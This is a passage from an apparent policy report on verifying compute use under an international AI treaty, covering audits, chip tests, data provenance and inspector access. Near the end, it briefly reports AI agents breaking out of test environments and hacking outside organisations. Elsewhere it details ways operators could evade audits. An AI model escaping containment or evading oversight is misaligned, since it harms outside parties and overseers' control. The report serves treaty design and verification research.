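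A third party would then verify the disclosure. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed SB 813 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also describes a problem with independence. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of AI tokens paid for by OpenAI, the company under scrutiny. Auditors who use AI to read millions of log entries would face similar bills, and a treaty would probably have to fund them without money from the companies being audited.

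### Making the chip-hours add up

To verify a disclosure, according to Lifland, auditors must check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using any other compute. Reconciliation, which compares the chip-hours available with those accounted for in the log, helps auditors look for hidden use at known sites.

Because the operator writes the log, it can always make the total come out right. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for both sides of the comparison. The number of chips counted on site, multiplied by the hours in the period, gives the chip-hours available. On the other side, the auditor should include only the chip-hours that they have managed to confirm:

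hidden chip-hours ≤ chip-hours available − chip-hours confirmed

An operator with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose its log assigns 40.2 million to jobs and 3.0 million (7%) to idle time. The auditor re-runs a sample and finds that the jobs needed at least 92% of the time claimed, which confirms 37.0 million chip-hours. That leaves 6.2 million unconfirmed, or 14% of the total. At the speeds assumed earlier, this would be enough to train about six models like the student in the teacher-and-student example. If the auditor could also confirm that the idle chips were idle, the unconfirmed time would fall to 3.2 million chip-hours, enough for about three.

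The remaining gap comes mostly from uncertainty about how long a declared job should take. An operator that can run its declared work 8% faster than it admits can use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently a given cluster could run a given workload, and how much power it would draw, as an open research problem.

Sites with several types of chip also need a common unit. Dean and Larsen would have companies convert everything to a unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the ratios they used. The choice of ratio can greatly change the result. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but has slightly more memory bandwidth. This means 10,000 H20s count as about 1,500 H100s by arithmetic but about 12,000 by bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. An operator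 that generated its rollouts on H20s could therefore report a much smaller capabilities share by using the arithmetic ratio.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. This seems more realistic for the amount than for the allocation. Reconciliation can reveal missing chip-hours, but it can't detect a false label. If an operator spends 5.6 million chip-hours generating training text and logs them as answers to customers, the total still adds up because the chips did run for that long.

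### Testing chips that are supposed to be idle

An inspector can test an idle chip by giving it a problem that takes a known amount of work and timing the reply. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, an essay from December 2025, describes a similar exchange for chips doing permitted work. The owner runs the work, modified so that it also depends on random bits from the auditor, which makes the computation verifiable.

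*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a study from February 2026, examines four kinds of test that don't depend on the chip's own counters or on the secure areas that processors provide for sensitive code. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of those areas.

One test is a proof of work, the method that Bitcoin uses. The inspector sends a random value, and the chip has to find an input x that meets this condition:

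H(x) < target

H is a hash function, so the chip can only try one input after another. If one input in a trillion works, the search takes a trillion attempts on average, while the inspector needs only one hash to check the answer. The study recommends hash functions that also use a lot of memory. Since a chip may find a working input early by luck, the inspector averages the search time over many rounds. After 100 rounds, this average is typically within about 10% of the true mean.

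Hashing doesn't use the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, so in a second test the chip multiplies two large matrices, A and B, which it derives from the inspector's random value. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns takes about 9 trillion operations, which take an H100 about 9 milliseconds at full speed. To check the chip's answer, C, the inspector can pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether C × r equals A × (B × r). This takes about 5,000 times fewer operations than computing C.

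Another test uses a long chain of calculations in which each step depends on the previous result. Extra chips can't speed up the chain, so a correct answer shows the machine kept working for a certain time. In the memory test, the chip must hash data that should already be in its memory. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, while fetching the same data from the host computer takes more than a second. A slow reply suggests something else was taking up the memory.

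The study presents these measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof. It reports that reply times shift when a chip is busy with other work. However, hash puzzles also use a lot of power and produce heat. In the example above, running the 1,400 chips (7% of 20,000) at 700 watts each would take about a megawatt just to show that they were doing nothing else. Operators could instead switch off chips they don't need on standby, and inspectors could confirm this with a power meter. Memory tests would be more useful for spare chips that have to stay ready.

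These tests would help close the 3.0-million-hour gap for idle time in the example, but they don't help with purpose.

### Working back from the training set

An auditor can also start with a finished model and work backwards. The log lists the code and datasets for each training job. The auditor can find the jobs that updated the model's weights, draw random documents from their datasets and check that each one has a source, such as a licence, a web crawl or an entry in a generation log.

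Comparing the documents with the generation logs would take little storage. In a year, 10,000 H100s might generate 78 trillion tokens. If the operator cuts these into passages of 50 tokens and stores an eight-byte hash of each, the index takes up about 12 terabytes, which fits on a single server. The auditor then hashes every run of 50 tokens in a sampled document and looks for matches. Any stretch of 99 or more tokens copied unchanged from the logs contains at least one complete indexed passage.

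Sampling 1,000 documents at random would estimate the share of copied text to within about three percentage points, enough to tell whether machine-generated text made up a tenth of the training set or half of it.

For reinforcement learning, the auditor can compare the number of rollouts as well as their text. A run like INTELLECT-2, with 4,096 rollouts per turn, should leave about two million rollouts in the generation log after 500 turns. If the log contains only half a million, either the rest must have come from chips outside the log or the log must be false. This comparison requires records of every weight update, and it works only if those updates took place at a declared site.

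If the operator recorded the hashes honestly, a match shows that a particular model on declared chips produced the passage at a particular time, but not that anyone intended it for training at the time. A customer might publish an answer on a website that the operator later downloads along with millions of other pages. So a few matches in a web crawl are unremarkable, but a dataset made almost entirely of matching passages would be hard to explain that way.

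| What happened to the text | What matching can establish |
|---|---|
| The operator copied it into a declared training set | Which model wrote it and when |
| A model on declared chips paraphrased it first | The paraphrase matches its own entry in the log, but linking it to the original requires the prompt |
| A model on undeclared chips paraphrased it | Probably nothing, because exact matching fails |
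| The operator sent it to an undeclared site for training | Nothing about its use, because the auditor has no training set to inspect |

Dean and Larsen count paraphrased customer text as text that feeds into training, but it is hard to detect. Changing one word in every few dozen is enough to defeat exact matching. Looser methods compare meaning instead of wording, but they can mistake two correct solutions to the same textbook problem for paraphrases, even if neither writer saw the other's work.

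Paraphrasing on undeclared chips would also need little compute. The student model in the earlier example learned from 2.5 trillion tokens. A model with one billion parameters could read and rewrite all of them on 16 H100s in about 46 days, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed when reading and 10% when writing. The MIRI draft lets clusters of that size go undeclared. A model this small would probably introduce errors, so an operator might prefer a larger one, which would take longer or need more chips.

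The auditor can still check who received the text after it has gone to another site. In the teacher-and-student example, generating the text takes 13% of the operator's chip-hours. If the operator logs this as serving customers, and all customers together account for 51% of the compute, about a quarter of the customer compute goes to fake accounts. If the auditor picked thirty accounts at random, weighted by compute, the sample would almost certainly include at least one fake account, however many false names the operator used.

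The auditor could then ask for contracts and payment records, or visit the customer. This should expose an invented customer, but a real company that buys text and passes it on would be much harder to identify. Lifland points out that a company can also run its own AI research on models served by another company. The work then appears in the other company's log as an ordinary sale.

### How large the error might be

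Dean and Larsen published their plan quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Even with legal penalties for false reports, executives might deceive the auditor, or staff might conspire without their leaders knowing.

Dean and Larsen also worry that disclosures could be distorted without anyone lying outright. A team short of compute might describe a borderline project as safety research, or a company might move capabilities work to an outside supplier. They would therefore have companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they do neither.

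They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported spending 15% of its compute on capabilities might really have spent 21%. An operator with 20,000 H100s could misreport about 2.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. That is more than twice the compute needed to train the student, but less than half of that needed to generate the teacher's text.

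An error of this size could hide all of a reinforcement-learning run's updates if they took less than 5% of its chip-hours, as in the earlier estimate, but the rollouts would be far too large to hide. An audit this accurate would therefore help enforce a cap on total capabilities work, but it couldn't enforce an inference-only rule by itself.

### Conversations the company doesn't keep

Some customers buy zero data retention, under which the company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers, with exceptions that vary by provider. Dean and Larsen's log would still record the account, model, number of tokens and chip-hours, but no transcript.

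If the company really deletes these conversations, it can't train on them later, so honest use of zero retention helps an inspector. But an operator could label its own data generation as a customer's private traffic. In the first example, customers use 21% of the compute, including the requests that the company later trains on. If half of that were under zero retention, about 10% of the company's compute would have no transcripts, which is more than the 6% error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

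The hashes of 50-token passages offer a partial solution. The operator could store them when the model answers and then delete the text. If the same text later appeared in a training set, the auditor would find a match without access to the conversation. Customers might still object, since anyone with the hashes could confirm a guess about a standard letter or form. An operator could also evade the check by paraphrasing the text before training on it.

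In a memo on 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and decided and what its AI did, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. He also told them to assess whether companies can justify zero data retention. The memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't prescribe how companies keep records, but it may encourage them to keep more of the information that a treaty audit would need.

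Where transcripts exist, AI models could read them for the auditors. The AI Futures Project suggests this would protect privacy better than having humans read them, because the auditors can shut a model down and wipe its memory afterwards. Both sides would have to trust the model and control what it reported.

### Records held by cloud companies

Developers that rent chips leave a second set of records with the cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares cloud companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, and to banks, which must verify their customers' identities. At a minimum, cloud companies have billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. They could probably use these to estimate how much compute a job took and whether it was training or inference.

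Cloud bills are useful to an auditor mainly because the developer didn't write them. If a developer's log covers 30 million chip-hours but its cloud bills add up to 35 million, the developer still has to account for the other 5 million. The bills can also reveal rented sites that are missing from the log. They would not reveal work that a supplier did for the developer, because those bills would be in the supplier's name.

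Cloud companies can't determine the purpose of a customer's computing from these records. The report concludes that the companies currently can't check what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The report expresses hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

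The records are also less independent when a developer owns its data centres or has an exclusive partnership with the company that does. The report would apply the same duties to compute that a company provides to itself, so that the company couldn't avoid them by calling the use internal. Under a treaty, however, the cloud company and the developer might both answer to the same government. Inspectors would then need to compare the bills with their own count of the chips.

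### What staff know

Engineers usually know why they are generating a dataset, even if the log is wrong about it, so interviews and whistleblower reports may be the most direct evidence of purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblowers might be enough to verify how American companies allocate compute if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. It would still prefer to place auditors inside the companies, with a privileged employee's access, to check that customer inference really serves customers and that the company doesn't train on the results.

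Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of coming forward, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Colleagues' decisions to speak up are correlated, because an operator can pick loyal people and because anyone who is afraid to speak probably has colleagues who feel the same. Falsifying a label also takes fewer accomplices than hiding a data centre, since the engineers who run the customer-facing service may not know that some of the accounts are fake. If AI agents write the prompts, filter the text and start the training jobs, very few people might know about the deception.

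Interviewers can ask several people separately where a dataset came from, then compare their answers with the log. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might eventually help, but warn that governments could abuse it. They favour whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and confidential reports, which would reduce the risk to legitimate secrets. Such programmes would also have to protect staff from their own governments, because the state may have ordered the treaty violation. An engineer could not then safely report it to the state, as in a domestic audit of a company, and would need a safe way to reach foreign inspectors.

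## The access rights inspectors would need

Every check depends on permission. A whistleblower can safely talk to a foreign inspector only if the treaty lets the inspector meet staff in private. The operator also has to let inspectors enter the site, fit a coil around a power cable to measure the current, re-run a sampled answer, and see which files a training job read. If two governments agree on a rule but leave access rights for later, neither can check whether the other is complying.

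Operators have good reasons to resist giving inspectors access. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. The access a state must give its rival to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley adds that better AI increases both the benefit and the risk of access, since software that can find violations in a set of records can also find secrets in them.

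### A right for every check

| Check | Right it requires | What the operator fears |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Enter declared sites and read serial numbers | A rival learns the site's layout and weak points |
| Measuring power | Install, seal and service probes | A probe contains a hidden transmitter |
| Recording or limiting traffic | Install and service taps | A tap copies weights or interrupts the service |
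| Looking for ways around probes and taps | Approve new cabling and watch repairs | Downtime, and early sight of new hardware |
| Recording reference signals | Borrow machines for short periods | Lost income, and foreign software on the machines |
| Making the chip-hours add up | Read workload logs | Job descriptions reveal research plans |
| Re-running a sample | Draw inputs and outputs at random | Exposure of customers' conversations |
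| Confirming which model ran | Load code and weights in a sealed environment | Theft of the weights |
| Asking about purpose | Interview staff without their managers | Leaked methods, or recruitment of spies |
| Looking for hidden chips | Visit undeclared sites at short notice | Espionage at military or commercial sites |
| Tracing what a model learned from | Sample training datasets and their source records | Leaked training methods |
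| Tracing what happened to an output | Read dated records of later use, including sales of text | Exposure of business partners and product plans |
| Matching rollouts to a model | Receive a commitment to every new version of the weights | The timing of updates reveals how training works |

Inspectors would need control of cabling and repairs, because a tap proves little if a technician can plug in a second cable beside it. Repairs would also be frequent. If one chip in twenty needs attention each year, a site with 100,000 chips has about 14 repairs a day, and any of them is a chance to swap a part or bypass a probe. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that guards or cameras continuously watch the perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspectors would check things that change more slowly, such as seals, at random.

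Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors spent thirteen years next to a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their task was simpler than inspecting AI compute would be, because data can leave a site over a network.

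The system overview assumes that neither side will trust a processor made by the other, even after inspecting it. Inspectors would therefore need the right to install their own probes and taps, and the operator would need the right to examine them. Inspectors could bring several identical copies of each device and let the operator choose which to install and which to take apart. An inspector who had hidden a transmitter in one copy couldn't be sure whether that copy would be installed or taken apart.

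Inspectors would also need to borrow machines. They need several days of reference recordings to fit a monitor to permitted work, and must then test it by running training disguised as that work. An agreement that bans training on declared chips therefore has to make an exception for these tests, and should require inspectors to use a throwaway model and wipe the machines afterwards.

### What synthetic data and rollouts add

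Inspectors need dataset records, logs of later use and the registration of changing weights only because models now generate much of what other models learn from. If developers trained only on text written by people and did no reinforcement learning, an inspector enforcing an inference-only rule would need to know what the declared chips ran, but not how the output was used afterwards.

Inspectors must keep the right to see dataset records after any pause in training ends, because operators could stockpile text from approved models during the pause. If a later agreement counted generation towards a FLOP cap, auditors would need to know how much compute operators had used to generate text that might be two years old. A treaty should oblige operators to keep generation records until well after training resumes. The records would take little storage if operators kept only hashes, as in the index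 of 50-token passages described earlier.

To trace a stored answer through logs of its later use, inspectors need access well beyond the data centre. The answer may sit on a server with no AI chips, pass through the data team's office computers, or be sold to another company. If the buyer is in a country that never signed the treaty, the only remaining evidence is the seller's contract and the payment.

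Under a rule that allows some reinforcement learning, registering weights as they change matters because inspectors can match a rollout to a model only if they know which version produced it. One example rule in the system overview would have developers commit to every intermediate version of a model, and to the training data used between versions, without revealing either. At 32 bytes per hash, the commitments to 500 versions take up only 16 kilobytes. But the operator also has to keep the versions themselves in case inspectors want to re-run something, and 500 copies of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing only the changes might cut this to a tenth if few weights change with each update.

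The registration would also have to be automatic. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors approve a training run in writing, which is reasonable once per run, but nobody could approve new weights by hand every few minutes. Inspectors could instead approve the plan for a run and let software record each new version of the weights.

This right isn't wholly new, because Shavit's 2023 design already required operators to keep intermediate weights as evidence of how a training run had gone. When training uses rollouts, inspectors also need the weights to identify what ordinary-looking inference machines are running.

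These additional rights cover the information that developers guard most closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A chip count reveals how large an operator is, but a sample of its training data, with notes on which texts it kept and discarded, reveals how it makes its models. An engineer who saw the sample and notes could remember the main points after leaving.

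### Protections as treaty terms

The protections proposed for verification are mostly technical, but they work only if the treaty also specifies who may do what and what happens when something goes wrong.

**Sealed evaluation rooms.** In the system overview, confidential data never leaves the operator's site, even in encrypted form. Sensors around the sealed computers monitor for radio signals and sound, and can send the inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors can't take home a machine that has held a rival's weights, so a treaty would also have to specify who wipes or destroys it and who watches.

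Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without learning anything about the weapon's design. Their prototype measured the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and showed only whether it met criteria both sides had agreed on. The governments never used it for real inspections, partly because the host had to be convinced that the device leaked nothing and the inspectors that its results could be trusted. Inspecting a sealed room full of AI chips involves the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

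Replay in the sealed room protects customers' privacy well, because software compares the two outputs and nobody has to read the conversation. Checking an output's purpose is more intrusive, because a person or an automated system has to examine its content.

Inspectors hold hashes that commit the operator to its records, while the operator keeps the records themselves. This protects secrets, but it also lets an operator hide a violation by claiming to have lost the relevant records. If the treaty excused 1% of records as lost, the operator could falsify 1% and claim to have lost whichever of them the inspectors picked. Operators should therefore have to report damaged records before inspectors draw each sample, and failing to produce a record afterwards should count as a breach. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state refusing to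 cooperate is hiding a violation. They suggest that an AI agreement could also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

Under agreed disclosures, the two sides decide in advance exactly what may leave the sealed room. How well this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. If inspectors run 3,200 checks a day and receive one bit for each, pass or fail, they get 400 bytes a day, or 146 kilobytes a year. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take nearly seven million years, but a page of notes on a training method, at about three kilobytes, would take eight days.

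A spy would find this channel hard to use in practice, because honest results are nearly all passes and a message encoded as failures would trigger an investigation. The parties could also reduce the disclosure to one result a day for the whole site, or 46 bytes a year. Inspectors would then know less about where a problem lay, so they would need the right to ask for more detail after a failure. This is a small example of the tension Daley describes, in which limits strict enough to protect methods also make anomalies harder to investigate.

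**Mixed inspection teams.** An operator may worry more about the inspectors than about their equipment. The system overview suggests that an operator could require each team to include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The obvious first step is to mix nationalities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 33 arms-control treaties. The parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases, while almost half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution. An institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

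The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues for inspectors from countries without leading AI companies, such as Australia, because they have no laboratories to favour and nothing to gain from a rival's methods. It concedes that China is unlikely to see Australia, an American ally, as neutral. Perhaps a team could include Australians, but China would probably also want an inspector it had chosen.

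Inspectors' pay is a less obvious weakness. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who has seen how one company trains its models would be a valuable hire for another. The treaty would need to raise salaries, restrict where inspectors could work afterwards, or both. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, far less than the price of a single large data centre.

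An inspectorate that holds secrets becomes a target, even if its staff are loyal. METR (2026), the AI evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face hack, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March 2026 and had probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near-misses. A treaty inspectorate would have to defend itself against the intelligence services of major powers. Its best protection is probably to hold as little as possible, which is another reason to leave the data with the operator and give the inspectors only hashes.

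### Declared sites and the IAEA

The IAEA runs the world's largest inspection system, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and the agency checks the amounts with inspections, seals and cameras. For years the agency concentrated on what states had declared. In 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme, parts of which had operated close to buildings the agency was already visiting.

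The agency's board responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice for another building at a site where they are already working. They can sample surfaces for traces of undeclared material. The state may shield commercially sensitive equipment from view if the agency can still do its job.

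A compute treaty could copy much of this. Chip factories and suppliers of high-speed networking equipment would take the place of centrifuge workshops, and the two-hour rule would suit a campus with several data halls. But nuclear inspectors may still find evidence after a hurried clean-up, because particles of enriched uranium can stay on a surface for years. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other once someone has wiped its memory, which might take 43 minutes. A visit on two hours' notice could still establish that the chips were there, which would already be a violation at an undeclared site, but it would rarely establish what they had been used for.

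An AI treaty would have to send inspectors into the leading AI programmes of the United States and China, which have kept the IAEA out of their most sensitive nuclear programmes. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, both accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered, and the American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities with national-security significance. Most of the agency's experience of intrusive inspection therefore comes from countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

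### Challenge inspections nobody requests

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest right to visit undeclared sites. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council, held within 12 hours, can stop the visit. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. It may then keep the inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours while they watch the exits.

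So as much as five days may pass between the warning and the inspectors' first look inside. This is tolerable for a chemical plant, where the vessels are large and residues linger. In a data centre, an operator could use those five days to erase every disk without removing anything from the site. The host's other protections fit AI even less well. The host may cover sensitive equipment, restrict inspectors to a random selection of rooms, and log off its computer systems. Inspectors could do little with logged-off computers except count them.

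No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the treaty's inspectorate to confirm the identity of the poison but did not demand an inspection in Russia. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and a guilty state gets a clean report. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues emphasise that states don't use the procedure when a great power backs the suspected violator. In an agreement between the United States and China, every important suspect would be a great power or be backed by one.

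They would therefore let a compute anomaly trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle, but only if false alarms were very rare. If monitors checked the power use of 100 compliant industrial sites every day, with the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used in one simulated test, they would send inspectors to innocent sites about 37 times a year. The host government would soon ask for a limit on visits, which would bring back the question of who decides which alarms to pursue.

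Inspectors would also need leads from sources other than the treaty's monitors. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, ten clauses forbid states to interfere with one another's satellites and other national surveillance, and seven more forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. An equivalent clause for AI would forbid a state to hide a data centre's power lines or cooling equipment from satellites. It would be easy to write and would not require foreigners to enter a building.

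### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometer readings didn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other matters, including how the inspections would work. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

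Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. A calculation for AI shows why experts could not have settled the matter. Suppose intelligence agencies identify 50 suspicious buildings in a year, one of which contains a hidden data centre, and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Visits allowed per year | Chance of visiting the hidden site |
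|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 7 | 14% |
| 25 | 50% |

Neither of the 1963 quotas would be reassuring. But if better satellite images cut the list to five buildings, three visits would have a 60% chance of including the hidden site, compared with 14% for seven visits among fifty. Governments might therefore gain more from narrowing the list than from arguing over the quota. The possibility of a visit also deters cheating, because the operator of a hidden site doesn't know whether it is on the list.

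As in 1963, negotiators who can't agree on access may save an AI treaty by dropping the parts that require the most access. In a compute treaty, they would most likely drop the dataset records and the logs of later use. The treaty would still cover chips, training updates and approved models, but operators could generate as much training data as they liked.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

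No government has yet negotiated any of these rights with a rival, but some outsiders already have access to AI companies. The European Commission has the broadest legal powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

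The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must provide access within a set time and may not impose technical limits that hinder it. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. For models on sale before August 2025, the enforcement powers start only in August 2027.

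Several of the regulation's safeguards would be worth copying. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must review the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months and check the expert's information security. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect secrets. A few named outside lawyers and specialists may receive unredacted documents containing business secrets, but they may not pass them on to their client.

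The Commission can make a company switch off logging of what evaluators do, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran. This provision would be hard to carry over to a treaty, because an operator that feared theft by a rival's inspectors would want that record. The treaty might instead let the operator keep a sealed log that both sides could open if they suspected theft.

For a treaty, the main gap is that the Commission evaluates models, while a compute inspectorate has to account for chips. The regulation's list of possible access is open-ended, but it doesn't include chip counts, probes, taps, workload logs or training datasets. The Act also exempts research and AI used solely for military or national-security purposes.

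In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. By 6 December, it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act, with its research exemption, covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. Training also happens before a product launch, so a treaty with the same exemption would leave out most of what it was meant to control.

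The EU also has leverage because companies that want European customers have to accept European evaluators. A government that trained a model for its own use would not have this reason to admit them.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has voluntarily given outsiders a closer look at training than EU law explicitly provides for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

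According to a METR description quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, along with test scores for internal models. It also held about 15 interviews. A treaty auditor would want much the same information to work out how many chip-hours went into rollouts, so the episode shows that a leading developer can share it with outsiders for eleven weeks and keep working.

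METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how a company can limit what inspectors publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

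METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It worked largely from data that the company provided, so this kind of assessment would be a poor way to find chips or jobs that a company had left out. The accounts of METR's work do not mention chip counts or measuring devices.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An independent evaluator that can publicly disagree with its host is valuable to a domestic audience that trusts the evaluator.

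This kind of access is spreading, though unevenly. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

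This would give a rival government little assurance. Beijing would see METR as an American nonprofit that spent eleven weeks at an American company by invitation and reported conclusions whose main evidence the company had removed. Anthropic decided what to remove after METR had seen the evidence and drawn its conclusions, but under a treaty the operator and the inspectors would have to agree on the form of the disclosure before either knew what the evidence would show.

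## One site worked through, from declaration to finding

Inspectors would have to run all these checks together, on far more chips than anyone has tested them on. This section works through an imaginary data centre of 100,000 chips under an inference-only rule, with the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000, each as fast as an H100, in 1,389 racks of 72 | Invented |
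| Use | 93% serving customers, 7% idle | Idle share from Dean and Larsen's example |
| Approved model | One, with 100 billion active parameters | Cankaya's replay example |
| Speed | 500 tokens per second on each busy chip | 10% of peak speed, as before |
| Records | 6,000 tokens each, so about 670 million a day | Average length from Cankaya |
| Network | No backend, and a cap of 1 MB/s per rack | One of the caps discussed earlier |
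| Honest records that fail replay | 1 in 10,000 | Invented |

The rule also requires the operator to report any output it keeps or sells for training. Otherwise, the operator could legally generate training text with the approved model, and inspectors would have no violation to find.

### Declaration and installation

The operator submits a register of its chips, a map of the cables, a hash of the approved model and a list of every kind of work the chips will do. The list must include routine work such as hardware tests and overnight bulk jobs, because a monitor fitted to the permitted work will raise an alarm at anything the list omits.

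Inspectors then count the chips and install a current probe on each one, a network tap on each rack and a power meter for the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a target cost for such equipment of less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Rahman's simulation implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At that price, the site's chips cost $5 billion, and the 1% target allows $500 per chip for everything the inspectors install.

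The probes would also produce too much data to send anywhere. Kimpson took about 200,000 two-byte readings a second from one chip. At that rate, the whole site would produce 40 gigabytes a second. Each probe would have to score its own readings and pass on only the result, so the operator would want to examine the probe's software as well as its wiring.

If teams fit monitoring equipment to 1,000 chips a day, installation takes 100 days. The operator keeps each hall switched off until its monitoring equipment works, so that it can't train a model in the last hall to be fitted. Inspectors then record the permitted work over several days and test the monitor with disguised training.

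The overview aims for installation within weeks or months, while *Verification for International AI Governance* expects data-centre verification to take a few years, even with a serious effort. The longer estimate looks more realistic for this site, which has 1,389 racks, because the pilot in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* covers only one. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also conclude that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

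### Eleven thousand alarms an hour
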